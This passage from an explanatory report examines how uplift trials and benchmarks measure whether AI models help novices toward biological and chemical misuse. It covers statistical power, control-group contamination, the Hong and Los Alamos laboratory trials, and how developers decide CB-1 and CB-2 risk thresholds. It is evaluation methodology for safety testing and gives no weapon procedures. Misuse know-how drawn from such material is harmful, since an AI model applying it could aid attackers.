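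Even so, 4 of the 76 people in the control group said in an exit survey that they had occasionally used AI. Leaving them out did not change any of the conclusions. Others may have used it without admitting it, though the true number would have to be much higher to matter. The restrictions also made the control group less realistic, because someone planning an attack could email an expert or post a question on a forum.

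*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* relied more on trust, because control participants had to choose the search engine's "Web" tab themselves to avoid AI summaries.

Practitioners told Paskov and colleagues that an "amnesty" after the trial, in which people can admit to cheating without a penalty, would let researchers exclude their data. But the people who cheat may be more determined or more skilled than the rest, and removing them from one group makes the groups less comparable. The 2026 guidelines therefore recommend that the main analysis keep everybody in their assigned group, whatever they did. A second analysis can then estimate the effect of using the model:

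$$\text{effect of use} = \frac{\text{difference between the groups}}{\text{share using AI in the model group} - \text{share using AI in the control group}}$$

If 80% of the model group and 10% of the control group used AI, a 7-point difference between the groups would imply a 10-point effect for people whose AI use depended on which group they were in. This calculation requires a good estimate of covert use, so the guidelines recommend activity logs and screen recordings.

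Bonuses for right answers may make participants try as hard as a real attacker would, but they also give the control group more reason to cheat.

### Models that change during the trial

A company can change its model at any time during a trial without telling anyone, whereas a drug stays the same throughout. A practitioner running a cybersecurity study told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun to refuse more requests after an update, and that the earlier version was no longer available.

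If the model is updated during a trial and everyone in the model group receives the update at the same time, the comparison with the control group is still fair, but it measures the effect of a changing system. If some participants finish before the update and others start after it, they have received different treatments.

Researchers sometimes deliberately let the models change during a trial. Hong and colleagues gave participants GPT-5 when it came out, about two weeks before the trial ended, and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the end. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, only 11% of participants used the model introduced halfway through, and the researchers found no significant effect on the results.

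Adding new models during a trial is realistic, since an attacker would switch too. But a developer deciding whether to release a particular model needs to know what that model does. The guidelines recommend fixing the version, and practitioners in the RAND interviews proposed that AI companies guarantee access to an unchanged version for the length of a study. However, a fixed model may be out of date by the end of a long trial.

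### Participants know whether they have the model

In a drug trial, a placebo can hide which group a person is in, but nobody has found an equivalent for a language model. Participants who know they have AI may work with more confidence, or make less effort because they expect the model to do the work. Those who know they don't have it may feel disadvantaged and give up sooner.

Hong and colleagues found that the groups reported similar levels of effort and frustration, which is some evidence against a large effect. But between the second and eighth weeks, people in the control group became more convinced that a model would have helped them, while participants who had a model became less convinced that it helped.

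A researcher who wants to isolate the model's technical ability should treat these expectations as a source of error. But a real attacker would also know they were using AI, so a change in confidence could be part of the real effect.

Researchers can at least blind the people who judge the results. In the laboratory trial, two coordinators collected and mixed the samples from both groups before anyone assessed them. The statistician and analysts wrote the analysis code before learning who had used a model. For written answers, the guidelines recommend removing identifying details, shuffling the answers and checking how often graders agree.

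### How many people a trial needs

Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. To calculate it, researchers often express the effect in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's scores spread around the average.

Take two groups of 25 people, the size of OpenAI's groups. Even if the model has no effect, their averages will usually differ by chance. The typical size of this chance difference, the standard error, is $\sqrt{2/25} \approx 0.28$ standard deviations. A one-sided test, which looks only for improvement, counts a result as significant at the 5% level if the difference is more than 1.645 standard errors. For an 80% chance of passing that line, the true effect has to be another 0.842 standard errors above it:

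$$d = (1.645 + 0.842)\sqrt{\frac{2}{25}} \approx 0.70$$

An effect of 0.70 standard deviations is large. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with the model would do better than about 76% of the control group. With an effect of 0.30, that figure would be about 62%, which could still matter a great deal if the task were dangerous.

Turning the formula around gives the number of people needed in each group:

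$$n = \frac{2(1.645 + 0.842)^2}{0.30^2} \approx 137$$

Because the effect is squared, halving it quadruples the number of people. The threshold for significance also makes a big difference, as these figures for 80% power show:

| Threshold | Smallest effect that 25 per group can detect | People per group needed to detect 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided, 20% | 0.48 | 63 |
| One-sided, 5% | 0.70 | 137 |
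| One-sided, 1% (5% divided between five tasks) | 0.90 | 223 |
| Two-sided, 0.5% | 1.03 | 296 |

Correcting for separate tests on five tasks raises the smallest detectable effect from 0.70 to 0.90 standard deviations. A developer can avoid this correction by naming one main outcome before the trial, as the guidelines recommend. That outcome could be the total score across the five tasks. The guidelines also suggest planning to detect an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations when earlier studies give no better estimate. Comparing how much a model helps two types of people, such as novices and experts, takes roughly four times as many participants as detecting the overall effect.

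Many misuse trials have been far too small for this. Gupta and colleagues list studies with as few as 8 or 10 participants. With five people in each group, the formula gives a smallest detectable effect of about 1.6 standard deviations. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* acknowledges that it had too little statistical power for a significant result, but argues that watching people work with AI is useful for more than testing hypotheses. That seems right, since a few participants can reveal where a model's advice confuses people even if they cannot show whether it helps on average.

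A larger trial can also turn out too small if fewer people succeed than expected. Hong and colleagues calculated that about 75 people per group would give them 90% power, assuming that the models raised the success rate from 18.8% to 40.4%. So few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the usual approximation, 80% power to detect that doubling would have required more than 300 people per group.

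A within-subject design, in which each participant works both with and without the model, needs fewer people. If participants' scores in the two conditions correlate at 0.5, a trial needs about 69 people to detect an effect of 0.30, compared with 274 split between two separate groups.

*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to study a harmless task, reproducing published results from the original code and data. Five people each attempted ten papers, five with an AI agent and five without. Sessions without the agent lasted 2.11 times as long as sessions with it, a statistically significant difference. The true gap was probably larger, because 5 of the 25 sessions without the agent hit the three-hour limit.

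All five participants in the trial had helped write the paper, so the results are weak evidence of how much other people would gain. The design also requires many tasks of similar difficulty, because people who repeat a task remember their first attempt. In a biological misuse trial, that would mean showing each participant a larger amount of dangerous material.

### Why a missed danger may justify a looser threshold

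The 5% threshold limits false alarms. With 25 people per group, a one-sided test at 5% would miss a real effect of 0.30 standard deviations about 72% of the time. OpenAI itself recognised that missing a danger could do far more harm than a false alarm. Let $q$ be the chance that the model is dangerous, $\beta$ the chance of missing the danger, and $\alpha$ the chance of a false alarm. If a miss costs $M$ and a false alarm costs $F$, then

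$$\text{expected cost} = q\beta M + (1 - q)\alpha F$$

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model provides an uplift of 0.30 standard deviations and a 90% chance that it provides none, and that a miss is 50 times as harmful as a false alarm. At the 5% threshold, the expected harm is about 3.6 times that of one false alarm. At a 20% threshold, the chance of a miss falls to 41% and the expected harm to about 2.2 times that of one false alarm. If both mistakes were equally harmful, the 5% threshold would be better, with an expected harm of 0.12 compared with 0.22.

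These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a developer should choose the threshold based on the consequences of each kind of mistake. With a 20% threshold, one in five harmless models would set off an alarm. That is tolerable if an alarm leads to a larger trial, but less tolerable if it stops a useful model from being released.

The 2026 guidelines recommend a stricter significance threshold, 0.5%, for new claims about the effects of AI, because early studies set precedents and a false result could mislead a young field. This makes sense for a published claim that AI improves people's performance. It would be far too strict as a condition for taking precautions, because a trial with 25 people per group would detect an effect of 0.30 standard deviations only about 4% of the time.

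The guidelines also recommend reporting the size of an effect with its uncertainty, and considering an equivalence test, which checks whether the data can rule out an effect large enough to matter. This seems a better approach for misuse. Suppose a developer considers an effect of 0.30 standard deviations dangerous, and the two groups get exactly the same average score. With 25 people per group, the one-sided 95% upper limit for the true effect is about 0.47, so the trial can't rule out a dangerous effect. With 137 per group, the limit is about 0.20, which is low enough to rule one out. A developer that had to pass such a test would have no incentive to run a small trial and treat a non-significant result as reassurance.

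### What practitioners told RAND

For RAND's study, Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies or were running them in July and August 2025. The interviews covered 16 studies, 15 of which were randomized controlled trials. The studies had between under 20 and nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110. A study with 110 participants split into two equal groups could detect an effect of about 0.47 standard deviations under the 5% one-sided test.

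Seven of the 16 studies covered in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) examined worst-case misuse in some way, and researchers did not expect to publish three of them because of security or commercial concerns. Only one interviewee worked at an AI company, so the findings may miss problems that arise in developers' own trials. The paper appeared in RAND's working paper series, whose papers may not have had formal peer review.

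The interviews produced nine challenges and nine proposed solutions. Most of the solutions apply to several challenges, but one way to pair them is:

| Challenge | Proposed solution |
|---|---|
| Tasks cover only some of the things people might do | Shared libraries of tasks |
| The right control group is unclear | Common conventions for control groups and baselines |
| The relevant people are hard to recruit | AI agents as extra participants in pilot studies |
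| Participants differ in their skill with AI | Measuring that skill and offering training |
| Models change during a study | Access to fixed versions |
| People in the control group use AI or learn from those who do | Monitoring, separation and better incentives |
| Participants know whether they have AI | Statistical analysis after the trial |
| Reports leave out important details | Advisory boards and different levels of access to reports |
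| Results may not apply to later models | Natural experiments, such as gradual product launches |

Misuse trials are particularly hard to make comprehensive because they can usually test only a few of the many routes an attacker could take. One interviewee warned that finding no uplift on one route does not rule out uplift on the others.

Suppose two routes lead to the same harm. Without a model, an attacker has a 20% chance of success on route A and 5% on route B. The model doesn't change the chance on route A but raises it to 40% on route B. A trial of route A would find no uplift, yet the chance of success for an attacker who picks the better route would rise from 20% to 40%. If the model raised the chance on route B to only 15%, a trial of that route would find an uplift of 10 points, but the attacker would still do best on route A and gain nothing from the model.

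Testers can let participants choose their own methods, but this makes the trial harder to run, especially in a laboratory, which would need equipment for every method. Planning exercises on paper can allow more freedom, but many of the practitioners interviewed for *STREAM (ChemBio)* considered these a highly dubious substitute for realistic threats.

Some of the proposed solutions suit misuse trials better than others. A shared library of tasks would spread the cost of designing them, but if dangerous tasks leaked, they could inform attackers and spoil later trials. Gradual product launches let developers cheaply compare ordinary users who have a new model with those still waiting for it, but they are much less useful for studying misuse, because a developer can't observe how often people in each group succeed in causing harm. AI agents could find badly written instructions before a trial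 begins, but Paskov and colleagues say that agents should complement human participants rather than replace them.

The guidelines would help with several of these problems, especially covert use and unclear control groups. But according to the guidelines, nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research, and some teams may find following all 33 too demanding.

### The cost of doing it again

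Hong and colleagues do not report the total cost of their trial, but it can be roughly estimated from the participants' hours. The 153 participants attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions each, or about 22,600 hours in total, which is more than 11 years of full-time work for one person. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, their pay would be about $450,000, not including staff, materials and a laboratory.

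A shorter trial is much cheaper. At the $100 an hour that Walsh reports, paying 50 experts for up to five hours each would cost OpenAI no more than $25,000. Two groups of 137 would cost up to $137,000, and recruiting 274 vetted biologists might be harder than covering their wages.

The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026. According to Paskov and colleagues, rigorous trials of long tasks can take months or years from design to completion. A developer that releases models every few months may have replaced the tested model before the results arrive.

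Testing a new model means recruiting people again. One interviewee said a trial is "not a static benchmark that you can just re-run". If the second trial finds a larger uplift, the reason may be partly that people have become better at using AI since the first. Including the old model in the second trial would separate this effect from the new model's, if the old model is still available and the developer can afford another group of participants.

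Researchers also have good reason to repeat a trial of the same model. The guidelines cite research on the social and behavioural sciences in which repeated studies typically found effects less than half as large as the original. If a first trial finds an effect of 0.60 standard deviations, researchers might plan the next one to detect an effect of 0.30, which requires four times as many people.

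Benchmarks are far easier to repeat, but they have their own problems. Nadgir and colleagues studied CORE-Bench Hard, a 45-task benchmark that asks AI agents to reproduce research results. They found errors in 15 tasks and shortcuts to the answer in 20. After they corrected the benchmark, the best agent scored 100% and the next four scored 97.4%, so accuracy no longer separated the leading agents. Scores also depended heavily on the software around the model. At the same reasoning setting, GPT-5.4 scored 94.9% with one set of tools and 51.3% with another.

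The table compares human trials with benchmarks and simulated users, using the evidence from this and earlier sections.

| | Human trials | Automated benchmarks | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | Real people make real mistakes, but trials restrict the routes they can take (Paskov and colleagues) | Low: models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, people using them in under 34.5% (Bean and colleagues) | Mixed: the best simulator scored 76.0 for resemblance to people, who scored 92.7 against each other (*Mind the Sim2Real Gap*) |
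| Causal inference | Strong with random assignment and a clean control group; 4 of 76 people admitted using AI (Hong and colleagues) | Weak: high scores on medical exam questions did not predict any benefit to users (Bean and colleagues) | Weak: the difficulty of a case for simulated patients was unrelated to its difficulty for people (Bean and colleagues) |
| Cost | High: about 22,600 participant hours in one trial (Hong and colleagues) | Usually low, but varies: one agent cost about 60% less than another with the same score (Nadgir and colleagues) | Low per conversation, but training one simulator drew on a collection of 7,336 human conversations (*ChatBench*) |
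| Speed | Slow: months or years for rigorous trials of long tasks (Paskov and colleagues) | Fast: a 45-minute limit applied to one attempt at a task (Nadgir and colleagues) | Fast enough to test 31 simulators on the same 165 tasks (*Mind the Sim2Real Gap*) |
| Repeatability | Poor: each new model requires new participants (Paskov and colleagues) | Good if the setup stays the same; changing the tools moved one model's score by 44 points (Nadgir and colleagues) | Moderate: changing the simulator moved an agent's success rate by almost 9 points (Seshadri and colleagues) |
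| Information hazard | High for dangerous tasks: OpenAI limited its study to 100 people partly for this reason | Lower, but questions can leak: participants found some posted in full online (*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*) | Lower: automated tests spare people some exposure to harmful content (*PersonaTeaming*) |

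## From finding information to carrying out the work

Most of the misuse trials described so far ended with a written answer or plan. Novices who used models did much better on written biology questions than novices who didn't, but an attacker would also have to do the physical work.

Suppose a procedure has ten steps and a novice has an 80% chance of getting each one right. The chance of completing all ten is $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%. If five of the steps depend only on information, and a model ensures the novice gets those five right, the chance rises to $0.8^5$, or about 33%. If only one step depends on information, perfect advice raises the chance to about 13%. A score on written questions does not show which case is more realistic.

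### Tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people pick up through practice and find hard to put into words. Hong and colleagues give the examples of keeping samples free of contamination and judging by eye whether cells are healthy.

A correct written procedure can still fail a beginner, because its author may leave out things that experienced people do without thinking. An instruction to wait until a sample looks right helps only someone who knows how it should look. Procedures also tend to describe only what happens when everything works. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* describes working out why a delicate experiment failed, and how to fix the next one, as an essential skill that nobody can learn from a textbook alone. A model can do more than a textbook because the user can describe the failure and ask about it. But the user has to notice what matters,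 and the patients in the medical trial by Bean and colleagues often left out important symptoms.

Specialists disagree about how much the need for tacit knowledge protects against misuse. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) warn biosecurity professionals against relying on it too heavily, because the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills.

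### Eight weeks in the laboratory

The trial by Hong and colleagues is the largest public test of whether models help novices with this kind of work. It ran from June to August 2025 and cost $1.9 million, according to co-author Luca Righetti's personal account for METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

None of the 153 participants had more than two weeks of practical experience with the main techniques. About 81% were undergraduates and half were studying biological sciences, so they probably knew more biology than most people.

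The trial had five tasks: using a pipette accurately, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The middle three formed the core sequence. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, explains that somebody who fails at any of these three could not make a virus from scratch. The researchers chose low-risk materials and kept the tasks separate, so participants never carried out a complete dangerous process.

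Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to find a procedure, choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and work out how to use the equipment. They could try as often as they liked. The model group could use any of the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests.

| Task | With models | Internet only | One-sided p-value |
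|---|---|---|---|
| Using a pipette | 82% | 78% | 0.33 |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% | 0.06 |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% | 0.75 |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% | 0.19 |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 0.29 |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.76 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The result for the core sequence is especially noisy because only nine people finished it, four with models and five without. If two more people in the model group had finished, that group would have been ahead.

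The best evidence of a benefit comes from the cell-growing task. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 80% succeeded with models and 63% without, a significant difference (p = 0.025). But excluding people who dropped out makes the groups less comparable, and the researchers did not correct for testing several tasks. People with models also succeeded about six days sooner on average. This is not independent evidence, because the average counts people who never succeeded as having taken the whole trial, so a higher success rate alone would lower it.

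Hong and colleagues also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps. The model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them, all except the final step of assembling DNA. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four. The count also depends on the choice of steps. It leaves out the halfway mark for virus production, which the researchers had registered in advance and which ten people in each group reached.

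### What a 1.4-fold uplift means

Because so few people finished the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks after the trial. Their statistical model uses each task's results to inform its estimates for the others, and accounts for differences in participants' ability. It estimates that access to AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). If 20% of novices would succeed with only the internet, about 28% would succeed if they also had AI (95% interval 15% to 52%).

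This makes it unlikely that mid-2025 AI models tripled the average novice's chance of success at such a task. They may still have doubled it, left it unchanged, or lowered it somewhat. The statistical model gives an 85.5% probability that they helped. Since these estimates are for the average novice, a few people could have benefited far more.

The researchers estimate that the models make somebody 1.32 times as likely to complete the core sequence, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Cubing 1.42 to get 2.9 would be a mistake, because participants had to succeed at growing cells before they could try to produce the virus, so the results for virus production already include any help with growing cells.

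The trial also left out some of the work an attacker would face, since participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or connect the tasks. This probably made success more common in both groups, but its effect on uplift is unclear. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst-case risk.

The results surprised most people who had tried to predict them. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, 77 specialists and experienced forecasters estimated what share of participants would complete the core sequence. Their median forecasts were 27% for participants with models and 12% for those without. The virologists were furthest off, at 40% and 30%, though there were only 17 of them.

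The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. Among those who answered again after learning the results, the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. For a hypothetical later trial in which 25% succeeded with models and 5% without, the forecasters put the risk at 0.7%. These are only judgments, but they suggest that a fivefold uplift in the laboratory would not mean five times the risk of an outbreak.

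### How participants used the models

People in the model group sent an average of 23 messages a day and spent more time with the models than on any single website. Yet both groups most often named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues suggest that people may learn some laboratory skills better from a demonstration than from text.

About 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model work out why an experiment had failed. But neither the number of images nor the amount of text exchanged with the models predicted who would succeed at growing cells. This is only weak evidence that heavier use doesn't help, because the estimates are imprecise and people who were struggling may have asked more questions.

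For DNA assembly, participants with models first requested materials sooner than the control group but requested the correct ones at about the same rate. The models often recommended the wrong materials. Joe Torres, who co-authored the trial, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes an analysis of the participants' transcripts in which SecureBio and RAND found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. This suggests that a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only obstacle. Newer models that give more accurate advice could help novices a lot if the participants failed because they followed bad advice, but not much if they failed only because they lacked tacit knowledge.

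METR gives another reason such a trial may understate what a model makes possible. Many participants may be slow to learn to use the model well, and other developers may need months to build tools that make it more useful.

### The pilot at Los Alamos

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (December 2025) describes a much smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein, a common procedure that takes about three days. The researchers randomly assigned five to use only the internet and the other five to use OpenAI's o1 model as well. Each person could make two attempts, and experts gave hints to those who got stuck.

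Four of the five people with the model completed the procedure, compared with three of the five without it. But a laboratory analysis found the protein in only three samples from the model group and two from the control group, so one person in each group had completed the procedure without producing detectable protein. Even if the model had made no difference, random assignment would have put at least three of the five confirmed successes in the model group half the time.

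The researchers learned more from watching people. In early sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT with voice and video. They found it distracting, and it gave instructions to press red buttons that the equipment didn't have. The o1 model seemed to avoid inventing buttons, but its long answers slowed people down. The researchers suggest that developers could reduce misuse by having models refuse to give specific instructions for operating common laboratory equipment.

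### Observing people or testing for significance

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* argues that statistical power and formal hypothesis testing do not make sense for uplift studies, because people differ too much in ability and motivation, and success is too hard to measure. It recommends recording mistakes and successes at each stage and giving observations of behaviour as much weight as numerical results. It also says that nobody currently needs these studies to give a single yes-or-no answer.

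An estimate of average uplift becomes less useful when a new model replaces the one tested, but knowing why people failed may help predict what the new model will change. In the larger trial, for example, the transcripts suggest that bad advice was one reason people failed, which the success rates could not show. Observing participants can also reveal where a safeguard might work.

Showing whether a model helped requires a control group, so observation alone isn't enough. Researchers can account for differences between people by randomizing and recruiting more participants, so those differences aren't a reason to give up on measurement. Some decisions, such as whether to release a model, also require a yes or no.

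Researchers can resolve part of the disagreement by treating the control group and the significance test as separate choices. They can keep the control group, report the size of the effect with its uncertainty, and study the transcripts to explain it. Hong and colleagues collected the data needed for this, though their study cost far more than the Los Alamos pilot.

The Los Alamos researchers also recommend choosing a task that almost nobody in the control group can complete, because a model can't add much if most people succeed without it. But the task can also be too hard. In the larger trial, almost nobody in either group finished the core sequence, which left little to compare. Their other suggestion, letting people attempt every stage even after failing an earlier one, would reduce this problem.

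### How many people it takes to see a rare success

An attack might need only one success, so a model that helped one novice in a hundred could still be dangerous. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* suggests, as a rule of thumb, that the number of people in the model group should be about one divided by the chance that an attacker would give up after a recent failure. For a determined attacker with a 1% chance of giving up, that means at least 100 people, because testers would want to detect successes that occur about 1% of the time.

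If each participant has a 1% chance of success, the chance of seeing at least one success among $n$ people is

$$1 - 0.99^n$$

If one person in 100 can succeed at a task, a trial with 100 people has only a 63% chance of seeing at least one success. Raising that chance to 95% requires 299 people. With five people, as at Los Alamos, the chance is about 5%.

The rule also treats the chance of giving up as if it were the chance of success. A persistent person learns from each failure, which weakens the defense that 100 people trying once could stand in for one person trying 100 times. That defense uses 100 because someone who gives up after 1% of failures would make up to about 100 attempts on average.

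A success does not establish uplift either, since somebody in the control group might have succeeded too. Suppose the true success rates are 1% with the model and zero without it. To show a difference, a one-sided test at the 5% level with equal groups would need at least five successes with the model and none without it. An 80% chance of that result requires about 670 people per group. So 299 people would be enough to notice that success was possible, but probably too few to show that the model was responsible.

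### Newer models and other ways of doing the work

AI companies have since released more capable models than those in either trial, and nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models. Active Site says it is committed to repeating its study. The forecasters Parry and colleagues surveyed expected a small change. Their median forecast was that 7% of the model group would complete the core sequence in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030.

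The transcript analysis gives some reason to expect a larger effect from newer models. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 give more accurate advice than those from mid-2025, including on choosing DNA pieces, where many participants had failed. But the accuracy of the advice doesn't show how many novices would recognise it, follow it and carry out the steps properly.

*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) points out that a novice could also avoid the physical work by using AI to design an experiment and having trained staff or an automated laboratory carry it out. A lack of practical skill would then matter much less, and trials in which novices do everything themselves could badly understate the uplift. To measure that uplift, testers would need a control group that designed experiments without AI and sent them to the same laboratory.

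## How developers combine automated tests with human trials

The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues lasted eight weeks and cost $1.9 million, so developers are unlikely to repeat it for every model. They run cheap automated tests first, and use expert red-teaming and human trials when those tests cannot rule out danger.

Developers rarely follow a strict order when they combine automated tests with human trials. A system card describes how a developer tested a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, lists automated tests, uplift trials and expert red-teaming together. Anthropic adds that it may skip uplift trials for a model that does not advance the frontier of AI capabilities, because the results would probably not change its assessment.

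### Why the cheap tests come first

Suppose a developer builds ten models and a human trial costs $1.9 million per model. Human trials of all ten would cost $19 million. If the developer can clear eight of them using automated benchmarks, trials of the other two would cost $3.8 million, and far fewer volunteers would see dangerous material.

The saving has a price, because nobody runs a trial on a model that the benchmarks have already cleared. Let $m_s$ be the chance that the screening tests clear a dangerous model, and $m_t$ the chance that a trial misses the danger in a model that reaches it. Then

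$$\text{chance of missing the danger} = m_s + (1 - m_s)\,m_t$$

If the screen misses 5% of dangerous models ($m_s$) and the trial misses 20% of those that reach it ($m_t$), the developer misses 24% overall. Even a perfect trial would not catch the 5% that the screen had already cleared. False alarms matter much less at the screening stage, since the trial can correct them. The screen should therefore clear almost no dangerous models, even if that means flagging many harmless ones.

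A low score when the model is tested alone is reasonable grounds for clearing it, unless refusals caused the low score. In most of the comparisons described earlier, the model alone did at least as well as the people using it. Anthropic found that refusals tended to lower results in red-teaming, uplift trials and some of its automated biology tests, so it took several of the scores from an earlier version of the model without safeguards.

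### When benchmarks stop clearing models

A benchmark is saturated when the leading models all score so well that it no longer distinguishes between them. A benchmark used for screening can become useless sooner, once every new model scores too high to reassure the developer.

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes how quickly this happened with the Virology Capabilities Test. Within a year, Claude models went from scoring below leading experts to comfortably above them, although the experts had answered questions in their own specialities. By September 2026, Mythos 5.1 was above the level that Anthropic treats as notable on three automated biology tests:

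| Test | Notable level | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Long virology task 1 | above 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Long virology task 2 | above 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.221 (expert average) | 0.58 |

On the virology test, two earlier models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 5, scored 0.59 and 0.55, respectively. With an older version of the testing software, Mythos 5 scored 0.56 and Opus 5 scored 0.59. Anthropic does not regard these differences as meaningful. The test could not rank the three models, even though all of them scored far below perfect.

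Anthropic had a similar problem with a test of whether a model could run a covert influence campaign. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and its targets were simulated people.

If automated benchmarks can't rule out dangerous capabilities in any new model, they no longer save developers the cost of a human trial. A developer can then run the trial, or assume the model is dangerous and add safeguards. Anthropic ran a trial and added safeguards for Claude Opus 4.

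### The trials that Anthropic and OpenAI describe

For the Claude 4 models, Anthropic gave participants up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other participants also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a non-profit's comparison of AI developers, reports that each group had 8 to 10 people. Anthropic recruited them through the contractors SepalAI and Mercor. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

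Anthropic reports that people with Claude scored much higher and made far fewer critical errors than people without it. Gupta and colleagues report uplift ratios of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4. With 8 to 10 people per group, an effect must be at least about 1.3 to 1.5 standard deviations for a standard two-sided test at the 5% level to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A trial this small could detect a very large effect, but the difference between the two models' ratios may be mostly noise.

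Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a set of protections that includes measures to stop the model from helping with certain weapons work. Its 2025 *System card* for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 covers a small human trial, expert red-teaming and automated tests. Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out the level of uplift that calls for these protections. This is a sensible way to use a small trial, because if Anthropic had required proof of danger before acting, the trial would have justified action only if the effect was very large.

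Anthropic had also run a laboratory pilot with eight people in 2024 and found no evidence of uplift. Everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet, which Anthropic took as a hint that tacit knowledge might be less of an obstacle than many people think. But the procedures were basic, and in the much larger trial by Hong and colleagues, only 9 of 153 novices completed the core tasks. Gupta and colleagues list another Anthropic trial from 2024, in which 30 experts in three groups showed no significant uplift from Claude 3.

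Anthropic continued to run human trials as its models improved. Its November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 lists a virology uplift trial alongside automated tests and red-teaming with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists two uplift trials, one in creative biology and one on virology protocols.

OpenAI found at most a mild uplift in its 2024 study of GPT-4, which it intended as an early warning. It then ran the three-condition trial of GPT-4o. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute listed no human uplift trial for OpenAI or five other developers, including Google DeepMind and Meta. The institute apparently counted only trials of recent models, since OpenAI had published its first trial a year and a half earlier.

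### Expert judgement instead of a new trial

Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare specialists whom a well-resourced team would need to develop new weapons. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it judged that the model fell short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models.

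Anthropic relied on expert judgement and automated tests for its CB-2 decision on Mythos 5.1. It lists uplift trials among its methods, but none of the human-run tests reported in the card had a group that worked without the model.

Experts in chemical and biological defence developed attack scenarios with the model and rated its "uplift" from 0 (no better than textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two of the chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and another gave it 0. These ratings are opinions about how useful the model was, not uplift in the sense of a measured difference between groups.

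Anthropic also commissioned an exercise that paired each of five biologists with an expert in language models and gave each pair 16 hours to plan the defence of a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The two pairs with a plant disease specialist scored slightly higher overall, but the best of the other three pairs beat one of them on every measure. Anthropic agrees with the organisers that the generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise in plant disease.

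The model may have closed that gap, or the task may not have required much specialist knowledge. Seven of nine participants thought they could not have completed the task without the model, but no team tried to do so.

The red-teaming showed that the model made optimistic plans and played down practical obstacles until somebody challenged it, then readily revised the plans. An automated test would probably have missed this. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried the errors into their plans.

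*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment published on the forum LessWrong, agrees with Anthropic that the model probably falls short of CB-2. But it objects that the decision depends too heavily on the subjective ratings of perhaps fewer than ten experts, and that Anthropic disclosed no independent assessment of the chemical and biological risks. It also suggests that one automated test may have understated the model's ability, because by its estimate the human participants received 2 to 10 times more resources than the model.

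The complaint about panel size seems right, because one chemist's score of 0 matters a lot in a panel of three and would hardly matter in a panel of 50.

Skipping a human trial is easier to defend for CB-1 than for CB-2. Anthropic already treats its leading models as having reached CB-1 and applies the corresponding protections, so another trial would be unlikely to change what it does. A trial could change the CB-2 decision, but it would need many teams of highly trained people, who are hard to recruit.

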